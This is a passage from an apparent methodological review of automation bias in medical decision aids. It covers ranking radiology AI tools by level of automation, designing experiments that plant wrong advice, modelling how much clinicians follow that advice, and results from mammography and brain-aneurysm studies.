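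The difference matters because the 2014 meta-analysis reported the greatest harm when automation crosses from analysing to choosing. Lyell and colleagues cite that finding as a concern about machine-learning devices. By their definition, 31 of their 49 devices cross that boundary, but many of those would not cross it under the 2014 definition. The finding also came from aids that broke down completely. The count is therefore poor evidence that most approved devices are especially dangerous when they give wrong advice.

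A researcher can avoid some of this confusion by naming the task before assigning a stage. A triage flag makes the decision if the task is to choose which scan to read first, but it only directs attention if the task is to decide whether the patient has had a stroke. Even with written definitions, the two investigators who sorted the devices reached only moderate to good agreement on the stages, with an intraclass correlation of 0.70 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.82), where 1 would be perfect agreement. Ideally, two people would rank the aids independently before an experiment starts, so that the results can't influence the ranking.

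Lyell and colleagues also classified the devices by autonomy, meaning how independently of the clinician a device does its task, and agreement was much better (0.97). They called 23 devices assistive because the clinician has to confirm the output or make the decision. Another 12 supplied information for the clinician to use, and 14 supplied decisions that someone could act on directly. All the devices that marked signs of disease were assistive, even though their stage was classified as choosing. Stage and autonomy therefore describe different things, and a researcher should record both.

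Legal categories are too coarse to replace these rankings. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* classifies both programs that label skin lesions benign or malignant and programs that recommend treatments as assisting systems. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* argues that dividing programs into assisting and autonomous misses too much, and that a scale should account for who monitors the program and whether there is a backup decision.

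European device law distinguishes software that informs a decision from software that drives it, according to the software's intended purpose. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that a program's practical influence depends on how people behave. It would still be a mistake to rank aids by that influence in an experiment. If the more automated aid is defined as the one people follow more often, the claim that people follow its errors more often is almost bound to be true.

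Newer counts cover far more devices, but sort them in other ways. Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026), in *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, classified the 1,357 entries on the FDA's list in January 2026 by function:

| Function | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting images and signals | 780 | 57.5% |
| Decision support and prediction | 380 | 28.0% |
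| Treatment planning and support | 104 | 7.7% |
| Measurement and modelling | 78 | 5.7% |
| Workflow and information management | 15 | 1.1% |

These functions don't correspond to stages. The largest group includes both programs that detect tumours and programs that reconstruct the image before anyone reads it. Triage alerts are in the decision-support group along with risk scores.

By June 2026 the list had grown to 1,614 entries, 1,230 of them in radiology (Alshahrani, 2026, *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*). About a quarter of the entries (399) were scanners and other imaging systems, where machine learning typically reduces noise, positions the patient or takes measurements rather than giving a separate diagnosis. Another 466 were under the two main codes for image-processing software, and 86 were under the code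 for radiological triage. Scanners and image processing make up just over half the list, and much of that software probably works at the earlier stages. This doesn't show that devices have become less automated since 2020, because Lyell and colleagues looked only for devices that support clinicians' tasks and decisions. The list counts each authorisation separately, and Alshahrani estimated that the entries represent about 1,195 different devices.

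Software used in breast imaging can produce similar outputs for different tasks. AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* describes a type of software that gives the probability that a woman will develop breast cancer in the future. Its makers do not intend it to detect cancer or guide the reading of the image. An experimenter could not treat that percentage as a less automated form of the advice "biopsy", because that advice is about cancer the woman may already have.

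### Formats that are hard to rank

A label such as "suspicious" usually comes from a probability and a threshold. The threshold depends on a judgement of how bad each mistake would be. If a missed cancer is 49 times as bad as a needless recall for more tests, a radiologist should recall every woman whose chance of cancer is above 1 in 50, or 2%. The radiologist makes that judgement herself if the program shows only the probability, but not if it shows a label. The label is therefore more automated under the 2014 rules, whether it counts as a later stage or just a higher level of analysis. But a label alone doesn't show whether the probability was 3% or 95%, so it also gives her less information than the probability would.

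A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most affected the classifier's output. It helps the radiologist gather information, while a label gives her a conclusion without a location, so the stage-by-stage test can't rank the two. The test does rank a label with a heatmap above a label alone. But the heatmap may also help her see that the program reacted to a harmless scar, so the more automated aid could cause a smaller fall (accuracy with correct advice minus accuracy with wrong advice). If the program shows a heatmap only when its output indicates cancer, the heatmap's presence also serves as a label.

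A single recommendation is more automated than a short list, because the program has narrowed the options further. But the same classifier error may make the recommendation wrong while the list still includes the right answer. Suppose a program's preferred category is wrong on 20 exams in 100, but its top three categories include the right one on 15 of those 20. Radiologists who see only the preferred category get wrong advice on all 20 exams, while those who see the list lack the right answer on only five. Comparing the groups on all 20 would mix the effect of automation with the effect of seeing the right answer, so researchers should analyse the 15 and the five separately.

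Advice can also appear before or after the radiologist gives her own answer. The program does the same work either way, so the 2014 rules give no reason to rank one above the other. But Sheridan and Verplank's scale also counts how much the person does, and a radiologist who commits to an answer first has done the whole reading herself, so late advice is less automated on that scale. It is probably clearer to treat timing as a separate factor and keep it the same for all the aids, because a radiologist who has already answered may also want to defend her answer.

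### Information and ease of checking

In all these cases, changing the format of the advice often also changes how much information people get and how easily they can check it. Someone who sees only "biopsy" may follow more wrong advice than someone who sees "6% chance of cancer, upper left" because the program has made the choice, because the display leaves out the probability, or because there is no location to inspect. An experiment that compares only these two displays can't separate these explanations. The icing experiment by Sarter and Schroeder may have had this problem, if the command display left out the location of the ice.

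One remedy is to build the more automated aid by adding to the simpler one without replacing any of it. Both groups should see the same image and the same probability, have the same time to check, and receive wrong advice on the same cases. The researcher can then ask whether the group with the simpler aid could work out everything the other group is told. If the program recommends a biopsy when the probability is above 2% and both groups know this, anyone who sees "6%" can work out the recommendation, so displaying it adds automation but no information.

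This control can leave the two aids barely different in automation. Comparing 6% with 2% takes almost no effort, so a program that does it for the radiologist takes over very little of her work. If performance falls equally in both groups, automation may make no difference, or the two aids may have differed too little in automation. The control works better at later stages, because a pre-filled report can save real work compared with a recommended category, even when both contain the same information. The life-support study had the same advantage, because all three of its aids displayed the same diagnosis.

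The step from an estimate to a recommendation is harder to isolate, but a researcher can at least separate it from the effect of showing a location. This takes four groups of radiologists, all of whom see the probability:

| | No recommendation | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No mark | Probability | Probability and recommendation |
| Mark | Probability and mark | Probability, mark and recommendation |

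If recommendations increase the fall in performance by a similar amount with and without a mark, the result supports the claim that wrong advice does more harm at higher automation. If they increase it only without a mark, the harm depends on how hard the advice is to check. The mark is itself a form of automation, so a smaller fall in the groups that have it would be evidence against a simple rule that more automation makes errors worse.

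The design suits false alarms best, because every group shown a mark can inspect the harmless spot that the program wrongly flagged. When the program misses a cancer, it may mark nothing, or it may mark the wrong place and draw attention away from the tumour. Marking then doesn't make the advice easier to check, so false alarms and missed cancers need separate analyses.

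## Planting wrong recommendations and measuring the fall

A researcher who has ranked two aids by level of automation can test them on three groups of radiologists reading the same mammograms. One group uses the less automated aid, another uses the more automated aid, and the third has no aid. The third group's accuracy is the unaided baseline.

The two aids should be equally accurate and, ideally, make the same errors. If both use the same score, the researcher can plant the same error in both by changing that score. For example, a false score of 1% on a mammogram with a tumour would appear as "1%" to one group and as "1%, no biopsy" to the other.

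### Rotating the wrong advice

Some radiologists should see each case with correct advice, and others should see it with wrong advice. Suppose there are 40 mammograms and the aid should be wrong on 20% of them. The researcher sorts the mammograms at random into five sets of eight, splits each aided group into five subgroups, and gives each subgroup wrong advice on a different set. Every radiologist in an aided group then gets wrong advice on eight mammograms, and every mammogram comes with wrong advice for a fifth of the group. The researcher can then measure the fall in performance from correct to wrong advice on the same 40 images.

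A trained classifier gives only one answer per image, so the researcher can overwrite some of its outputs with seeded errors. Another option is to train two classifiers, choose images that only one of them gets right, and present both as the same program. The wrong advice then consists of a model's real mistakes, but the study leaves out images that both classifiers get right or both get wrong, which probably include the easiest and the hardest.

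Experiments on medical advice don't always vary which cases come with wrong advice from one participant to the next. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) gave 92 radiologists simulated AI suggestions on 15 mammograms, and everyone saw the same errors on the same cases. If radiologists do worse on those cases, the advice may be responsible, or the cases may be harder.

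### Why a classifier's own errors mislead

Classifiers tend to go wrong on cases that people also find hard, which is a problem for a researcher who waits for a real classifier to make errors instead of planting them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared committees of three people with two language models on questions about AI safety. People's and models' errors had a correlation of 0.41, where 0 means no relation. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) also found that people were likely to err where the AI was.

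*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets in which real models advised on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. In cases where one person working alone disagreed with the AI, a second person working alone was right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% of the time when it was wrong.

This choice of cases should, if anything, have hidden the pattern. The AI was right on cases the first person had got wrong, which suggests those cases were hard, and wrong on cases the first person had got right. The real difference in difficulty is therefore probably larger than these figures show.

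The overlap does not appear in every study. In the 2026 pilot *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, the AI did poorly on seven of 30 cases and radiologists on six. Both did poorly on only one case, about as many as expected by chance. But 30 cases are too few to show that the two kinds of error are unrelated.

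If the cases an aid gets wrong are also harder for people, performance can fall on those cases even when nobody follows the aid's advice. Suppose unaided radiologists are right on 83% of the cases a classifier gets right and on 53% of those it gets wrong. Radiologists who ignored the classifier would still show a fall of 30 percentage points, which a careless researcher would attribute to the wrong advice.

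An unaided baseline on the same cases shows how often people err without the wrong advice. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read 90 chest X-rays without advice and then again with simulated AI results, 12 of them wrong. Without advice, the radiologists were wrong 51.4% of the time on the eight cases that later carried a false alarm, but only 2.7% of the time on the four that later carried a false "normal".

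The radiologists in this study served as their own baseline, with at least a month between sessions. This removes differences in skill between groups, which matters when only a few people take part. But the session without AI always came first, so practice or memory of the images could have affected results in the later sessions. Using a separate unaided group avoids that problem but requires more radiologists.

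Rotation spreads the errors evenly over easy and hard cases, so it measures the effect of wrong advice fairly, but it may exaggerate how well radiologists would cope with a classifier's own errors. A hospital needs to know both, so the researcher can add a separate set of natural errors with its own unaided baseline.

### A simple model of the fall

Let h be the radiologist's unaided accuracy, p the aid's accuracy, and r the following rate, the share of cases on which she adopts the aid's answer in place of her own.

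When the advice is correct, she is right if she follows it, which happens with probability r. If she doesn't follow it, which happens with probability 1 − r, she is right with probability h. When the advice is wrong, she can be right only if she doesn't follow it. This gives:

- Accuracy with correct advice: r + (1 − r)h
- Accuracy with wrong advice: (1 − r)h
- Fall: r

The advice is correct in a share p of the cases, so overall accuracy is p[r + (1 − r)h] + (1 − p)(1 − r)h, which simplifies to h + r(p − h).

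In this model, the fall equals the rate at which the radiologist follows the aid, regardless of the radiologist's skill or the aid's accuracy. Following the aid more often therefore makes the fall larger, but it also raises overall accuracy if the aid is more accurate than the radiologist.

Suppose radiologists are right on 80% of cases without help and the aid is right on 90%. If they follow the less automated aid on 30% of cases and the more automated aid on 60%, the results are:

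| | Less automated aid | More automated aid |
|---|---|---|
| Following rate | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy with correct advice | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Fall | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The more automated aid doubles the fall but raises overall accuracy by three percentage points. In 1,000 cases, it leads to 54 fewer errors on the 900 with correct advice and 24 more errors on the 100 with wrong advice. The less automated aid would be the better choice if each extra error did more than 2.25 times as much harm as each error avoided.

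The model makes four assumptions:

- Radiologists follow correct and wrong advice equally often.
- They are no more likely to follow the aid when their own answer would have been wrong.
- When they don't follow it, they are as accurate as they would be without it.
- The cases with correct advice and the cases with wrong advice are equally hard.

Rotating the errors ensures that the last assumption holds. If a study uses a classifier's natural errors, unaided accuracy is h₁ on the cases the aid gets right and h₂ on those it gets wrong, and the fall becomes r + (1 − r)(h₁ − h₂). With the earlier figures of 83% and 53%, which still average 80% for an aid that is right on 90% of cases, the falls for the two aids are 0.51 and 0.72. Both are too large, but the difference between them shrinks from 0.30 to 0.21. Natural errors can therefore overstate the harm from each aid while understating the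 difference between aids.

The third assumption can fail if considering the advice takes time or attention. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013) give an example in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (the online copy is dated 2013, but the paper comes from the expert-systems era of the 1980s). An aid is right 70% of the time, its user is right 60% of the time alone, and the user accepts half of the advice. The simple model gives an overall accuracy of 0.65, halfway between the two. But Lehner and his coauthors assumed that a user who considers and rejects the advice has less time left to decide, and so is right in only 40% of those cases. Overall accuracy is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.55, which is lower than the user's 0.60 without the aid.

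The fall doesn't measure this loss. In the example, accuracy drops from 0.80 to 0.70 with correct advice and from 0.30 to 0.20 with wrong advice, so the fall stays at 0.50. Only the overall comparison with the unaided baseline shows that the aid is lowering the user's accuracy. The unaided group should therefore have the same time per case as the others, and the researcher should record how long everyone takes.

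### Following correct advice more often than wrong advice

People can usually tell good advice from bad to some degree, so the first assumption is too strict. The remedy is to use two rates of following advice, r₁ for correct advice and r₂ for wrong advice. Accuracy is then r₁ + (1 − r₁)h with correct advice and (1 − r₂)h with wrong advice.

Suppose radiologists using a third aid follow its advice in 80% of cases where it is correct and 30% where it is wrong, and their unaided accuracy is still 80%. They are right in 96% of cases with correct advice and 56% of cases with wrong advice. The fall is 0.40, a third larger than the 0.30 for the less automated aid in the table. Accuracy with wrong advice is 56% for both aids, so the whole increase comes from better performance when the advice is correct. Overall accuracy rises to 92%.

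A larger fall therefore does not necessarily mean more harm. An aid could reduce the harm from its own errors and still have a larger fall if it improved performance with correct advice by a greater amount.

Berger and colleagues used a similar formula for their ten datasets, with rates that apply only when the person and the AI disagree. This doesn't change the arithmetic, since adopting an answer you already hold makes no difference. On average, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. With h = 0.8 and p = 0.9, those rates would produce a fall of about 0.23 and an overall accuracy of about 84.5%.

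A gap between the two rates doesn't prove that people can spot the aid's mistakes. A radiologist may follow the aid when she is unsure of an image because she knows her own limits. If she is wrong more often when she is unsure, she will adopt more correct advice than wrong advice without judging the advice itself. Lehner and his coauthors treated knowing one's own limits and judging the advice as separate skills. To separate them, a researcher could ask for the radiologist's own answer and confidence before showing the advice, though asking first may change how she uses the aid.

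*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a related distinction between how often people follow an aid and how well they tell its good advice from its bad. Increasing either can raise overall accuracy. But when people follow the aid more often, they also adopt more of its wrong recommendations, whereas they adopt fewer when they judge its advice better.

Neither following rate is the same as the rate of agreement with the aid. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that agreement alone does not show how the advice influenced people. On a yes-or-no task with an unaided accuracy of 80%, someone who ignores wrong recommendations will still agree with 20% of them through her own mistakes. If she follows 30% of wrong recommendations and ignores the rest, she will agree with 44% of them. A study that reports 44% as the aid's influence overstates that influence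 by almost half.

If nobody gives an answer before seeing the advice, the researcher can estimate the rates from the unaided group:

- Following rate for correct advice: the gain in accuracy over the baseline, divided by 1 − h
- Following rate for wrong advice: the loss in accuracy from the baseline, divided by h

The denominators are the shares of people who could change their answer for the better or for the worse. Berger and colleagues made this calculation case by case for the studies that had separate groups. They set negative estimates to zero, which tends to inflate the average when few people have judged each case. Averaging over all the cases before dividing avoids this inflation.

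These calculations can change how we interpret an experiment. In the version of Bernstein and colleagues' experiment where the AI result stayed on the patient's record and no box marked the suspicious area, radiologists missed 33.0% of the cancers that the AI had called normal, about 30 points above the baseline. They also raised a false alarm on 86.0% of the healthy cases that the AI had called abnormal, about 35 points above the baseline. The two rises are similar in size, but the radiologists' unaided answers were right for 97.3% of these cancers and only 48.6% of these healthy cases. The wrong advice therefore overturned about 31% of the correct answers about cancers and about 71% of the correct answers about healthy patients. These estimates are rough because the analysis included only five radiologists and few cases.

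### The comparison that tests the claim

To test both halves of the human-factors claim, an experiment must compare accuracy with the more and less automated aids on the same cases. It must measure how much the more automated aid raises accuracy when the advice is correct and how much it lowers accuracy when the advice is wrong. The second measurement tests the prediction about failure, so accuracy with wrong advice is the experiment's most important result.

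The difference between the two aids' falls is the sum of these two effects:

(larger fall − smaller fall) = (gain with correct advice) + (loss with wrong advice)

Doubling the rate at which users follow the advice, from 0.3 to 0.6, increases the fall by 30 points, of which 6 come from the gain and 24 from the loss. With the third aid, the fall increases by 10 points, all from the gain.

To compare the falls, a statistician would test for an interaction, meaning that the effect of wrong advice depends on which aid a person has. Parasuraman and colleagues ran such a test in a 2012 targeting experiment, but they compared two genetic groups using the same simulated aid. The groups differed clearly in how much accuracy they lost on wrong-advice trials (F(1,98) = 49.2, p < .0001). A test of automation would compare two aids instead of two genetic groups.

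A significant interaction would show that the falls differ, but it would not establish that wrong advice does more harm at higher automation, because a larger gain from correct advice might explain the whole difference. The researcher should report the gain and the loss separately, each with a confidence interval, along with the interaction.

Whether one fall is larger than another can also depend on the scale. Suppose wrong advice lowers accuracy from 90% to 60% with one aid and from 98% to 68% with another. Both falls are 30 percentage points, so there is no interaction on that scale. But many researchers analyse right and wrong answers with logistic regression, which compares odds. Wrong advice divides the odds of a correct answer by 6 with the first aid and by about 23 with the second, so the regression could show a strong interaction. If the question is about percentage points, researchers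 need to convert the model's results back to that scale.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of a fall with two sources. The researchers asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from a language model, GPT-5.1. They chose cars so that the model was right about 75% of them. One group saw only the model's overall verdict, while another also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, with explanations for all three.

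| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Fall (calculated) | 24.0 points | 42.0 points |
| Overall accuracy | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People with the fuller display made better decisions overall, but their performance fell 18 points more when the advice was wrong. Just over half of that difference comes from their better performance with correct advice. The rest comes from worse performance with wrong advice, and the evidence for it is weaker because results on the wrong-advice cases did not differ significantly across the study's four groups (p = .218).

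The fuller display gave people more information but did not clearly take over more of the decision, so this is not a test of higher automation. The wrong advice also came from the model's natural errors, and without an unaided group there is no way to tell how much of either fall reflects cars that were harder to judge.

### Rare and frequent errors

Frequent errors give the researcher more data from each person, but they also change how people treat the aid. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, had 193 people choose vehicles for 120 simulated missions. The aid's advice was correct on either 65% or 90% of missions. People accepted wrong advice more often from the more reliable aid, even when the display showed more of how the aid had reached its recommendation. They also rejected correct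 advice more often from the less reliable aid, but the fuller display removed that difference.

Earlier work suggests the same. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) describes an experiment in which people noticed more failures when automation was less reliable, though fewer than people who worked by hand. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) summarises research in which people depended more on automation when it was more reliable, but the increase was smaller than the improvement in reliability justified.

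A study that plants errors in 30% of cases may therefore measure a smaller fall than a hospital would see with a program that is wrong in 5%. Combining the study's following rate with the hospital's error rate in the formula for overall accuracy would also be a mistake, because the following rate would probably differ in the hospital. If the budget allows, the researcher can test both aids at a low and a high error rate. Otherwise, the planted rate should be as close to the real one as the number of participants permits.

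Rezazade Mehrizi and his coauthors provided one suggestion for each breast and made eight of the 30 suggestions wrong (27%). They wanted enough errors to study without making radiologists distrust the suggestions altogether. Bernstein's team made 12 of 90 results wrong (13%).

### The position and size of the errors

The position of the errors matters because people become more careful after they notice one, as in the life-support experiments. In a 2023 mammography experiment, Dratsch and colleagues made the first 10 of 50 simulated suggestions correct, to establish the program's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). This is a reasonable way to study people who trust an aid, but the results may not apply to a radiologist who encountered several errors in her first week with a program.

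Whatever the order, it has to be the same for both aids. If the first error comes on case 3 with one aid and case 20 with the other, the two groups will have learned different things about their aids by the middle of the session.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether people react differently to errors on tasks that look easy. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with errors deliberately induced in one, three or five of them. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on tasks that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, but the difference was not significant. The bids measure willingness to use a tool, so they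 don't show whether people would notice a wrong recommendation.

Larger errors are easier to catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked ratings that a system of language models had given to teaching videos. The researchers had replaced some of the ratings with wrong ones. The experts caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. Rezazade Mehrizi's team planted six errors of one BI-RADS category and two errors of two categories, because they expected small errors to be more common in practice. They also used equal numbers of suggestions that were too high and too low.

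People can catch an error without correcting it. The *EduPanel* experts revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI's rating was a planted error, little more than the 17% where it was correct. A study that asks people whether they agree with the advice should therefore also record their final decision, which is what affects the patient.

### Feedback and exclusions

In Gegoff's experiment, people learned after every mission whether the aid had been right. With such feedback, they can work out within a session how reliable the aid is, and they may also learn which kinds of case it gets wrong. A radiologist reading screening mammograms gets no such feedback. Unless the purpose is to study learning, researchers should withhold feedback until the end, or at least give both groups the same amount.

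Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, also gave feedback on each trial. Students sorted shapes into two categories with simulated aids that were right 82% or 50% of the time. In the first of two experiments, accuracy was 8 points higher with correct advice than with wrong advice on difficult shapes and 4 points higher on easy ones. The gap was clear only with the more reliable aid.

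These gaps are probably too small, because the researchers excluded four of the 36 students for scoring below 50% on difficult shapes when the more reliable aid was wrong. They took such low scores as a sign that the students weren't engaged, but a student who trusted the aid completely would have scored close to zero on those trials. The rule may therefore have removed the students whom wrong advice misled most. It is safer to judge attention by performance on unaided cases, with a cut-off set in advance.

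### How many people and cases

The life-support experiment had 14 people per group, and each person responded once to the critical wrong diagnosis. With groups that small, a difference between two aids must be about 50 percentage points for a study to detect it 80% of the time, for instance if 25% of people follow the advice with one aid and 75% with the other. This estimate uses a standard approximation for a two-sided test of two proportions at the 5% level. With Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious with small samples, the difference would have to be about 58 points.

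Few plausible effects are that large. In the worked example, doubling the following rate lowered accuracy with wrong advice by 24 points, from 56% to 32%. Detecting that drop with one answer per person would take about 66 people in each group. Detecting a 10-point drop, from 56% to 46%, would take about 390 in each group.

Giving each person more wrong recommendations lets a study detect smaller differences, but only to a limit. If 14 people per group each saw eight, and all their answers were independent, the smallest detectable difference would fall to about 19 points. But someone who follows one wrong recommendation is likely to follow others. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between answers by the same person, the smallest detectable difference would be about 29 points, and extra cases could not bring it below about 23 without more people.

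The experiment also needs enough different cases. Apart from the effects of the displays, accuracy in the used-car experiment varied a lot from car to car but hardly at all from person to person. Bernstein's team planted only four false "normal" results, so one unusual X-ray could have shifted their estimate a lot. The analysis should treat the cases, like the people, as a sample, or it will overstate how well the result applies to new images.

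A study can have enough people to detect a difference in overall accuracy but too few to detect one when the advice is wrong. Mishra and colleagues calculated that 60 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 5.93 points in overall accuracy across the 16 cars each person judged. The advice was wrong on only four of those cars. Assuming independent answers, a rough calculation puts the smallest detectable difference on these four at about 12 or 13 points, which is larger than the 8.4-point difference between the two groups in the table.

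## Radiologists given one form of advice that is sometimes wrong

Most experiments that give radiologists wrong advice use only one aid, so they can't show whether a more automated aid would have caused a larger fall in accuracy. They can still show whether accuracy falls when the aid is wrong, and which radiologists' accuracy falls the most.

### Wrong categories in mammography

The largest falls come from an experiment with BI-RADS categories for mammograms. Five of the categories cover most finished readings:

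| Category | Meaning | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing to report | Routine screening |
| 2 | A harmless finding | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably harmless, with at most a 2% chance of cancer | Another scan in about six months |
| 4 | Suspicious, with a chance of cancer between 2% and 95% | Biopsy |
| 5 | Almost certainly cancer | Biopsy |

Category 0 means the radiologist needs more images, and category 6 is for cancers that a biopsy has already confirmed. Confusing categories 1 and 2 makes little difference to the patient, but a mix-up between 3 and 4 can change whether she has a biopsy.

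Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign categories to 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system, though the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The display showed a suggested category and a heatmap. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Radiologists | Accuracy with correct suggestion | Accuracy with wrong suggestion | Fall (calculated) |
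|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The very experienced radiologists had been practising for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They still gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

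All three groups did about equally well with correct suggestions, so their falls in performance differ almost entirely because of how they did with wrong ones. The most experienced group had only five people, but its advantage is too large to be explained by chance differences between readers. Rough 95% intervals for accuracy with wrong suggestions are 34% to 57% for this group and 10% to 29% for the inexperienced group.

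The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which can lead to a needless scan or biopsy. On the researchers' measure of bias, they averaged 4.0 for these suggestions, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced group and 1.2 for the very experienced group.

### What the missing baseline hides

The experiment didn't measure how the radiologists performed without suggestions. The researchers acknowledged this limitation, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of each fall is harm from wrong suggestions and how much is the loss of the benefit from correct ones.

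The inexperienced group's results are consistent with very different effects of the aid. The table shows two possibilities, assuming that the mammograms with correct and wrong suggestions were equally hard and that the 79.7% applies to the 28 correct suggestions among the last 40.

| | If unaided accuracy was 49% | If unaided accuracy was 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Following rate for correct suggestions | 60% | 19% |
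| Following rate for wrong suggestions | 60% | 74% |
| Accuracy with the aid on the 40 mammograms | 62% | 62% |
| Effect of the aid on accuracy | 12 points better | 13 points worse |

In the first account, the radiologists followed most suggestions, correct or wrong, and gained overall even though 30% of the suggestions were wrong. In the second, they gained little from correct suggestions and lost a great deal from wrong ones. The fall is 59.9 points in both accounts.

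The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the others, especially for inexperienced radiologists, which would have made the fall look larger. But if the wrong suggestions had done no harm, the inexperienced radiologists would have got four in five of these mammograms wrong even without them, about as bad as picking one of the five categories at random. So the suggestions almost certainly did harm, though we don't know how much.

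The effect may be a different size in a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the error rate was far higher than in systems used clinically and that the readings had no consequences for patients. It also describes an experiment in which wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from AI or a human expert. Some of the fall in performance in mammography may therefore reflect how doctors treat advice in general.

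### False alarms from commercial software

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested a real product, mdbrain, and also measured performance without it. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 brain scans. The software marked suspected aneurysms on the images. On ten of the scans, it had raised at least one false alarm by marking a normal feature, such as a loop in a blood vessel. On the other ten, it had marked a real aneurysm and made no mistakes.

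Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. Each session mixed aided and unaided scans, so practice could not favour one condition. The researchers built up the radiologists' trust by first showing them five correct examples, and told them to look at the software's marks before the original images.

For each part of the arteries, the radiologists rated the presence of an aneurysm from 1 ("certainly not present") to 4 ("certainly present"). The table shows their ratings of the places that the software wrongly marked. Each group of three radiologists gave 30 ratings.

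| Experience | Rated "certainly not present", unaided | Same rating with software | MRI follow-up recommended, unaided | Same recommendation with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 19 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

The false alarms clearly affected the inexperienced radiologists, who were in their first year or so of neuroradiology. The changes in the other two groups were not significant, but each of those groups had only three people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

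The inexperienced radiologists' decisions about follow-up changed more clearly than their diagnoses. Their specificity, the share of patients without an aneurysm whom they correctly cleared, dropped from 81% to 66%, but the drop was not significant. They also recommended an MRI scan for 12 more of the 30 false alarms. Two of the nine radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it, so wrong advice can lead to an extra scan even when it doesn't mislead the radiologist.

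The same inexperienced radiologists gained the most from the software. They found 69% of the aneurysms unaided and all of them with it. They would probably gain less in everyday work, because the researchers chose half the scans for having an aneurysm that the software had marked correctly. For the same reason, we can learn little from the results about what happens when the software misses one.

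Another study from 2025, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, compared people's answers before and after they saw an AI system's heatmap and yes-or-no decision. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was correct and dropped by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, it rose by 13.0 points and dropped by 9.6.

Subtracting one change from the other gives a fall of 18.2 points for everyone and 22.6 for students. Each person's first answer is the baseline, so harder cases don't inflate these falls as they might in the mammography experiment. But the falls could be larger when people see the advice before committing to an answer.

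### Cancers that the software leaves unmarked

From the late 1990s, long before today's AI, hospitals used computer-aided detection (CAD) software to mark suspicious spots on mammograms. In 2004, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues compared readers who had the output of a real CAD system with readers who examined the same mammograms without it. They deliberately included many cancers on which the system had failed. Readers with CAD were less likely to detect the cancers it had left unmarked, even though its makers intended the marks only as a reminder to look again.

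A 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues pooled experiments on computerised advice in medicine and found that wrong advice raised the risk of commission errors by 26% in relative terms. If doctors make the wrong decision in 20% of cases without advice, they would do so in about 25% with wrong advice, an increase of five percentage points. This can't be compared with the 59.9-point fall in the mammography experiment, which compared wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice.

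Recent software seems to have the same problem with unmarked cancers. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with commercial software from Lunit, which marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers chose the cases so that the software missed 14 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 healthy women.

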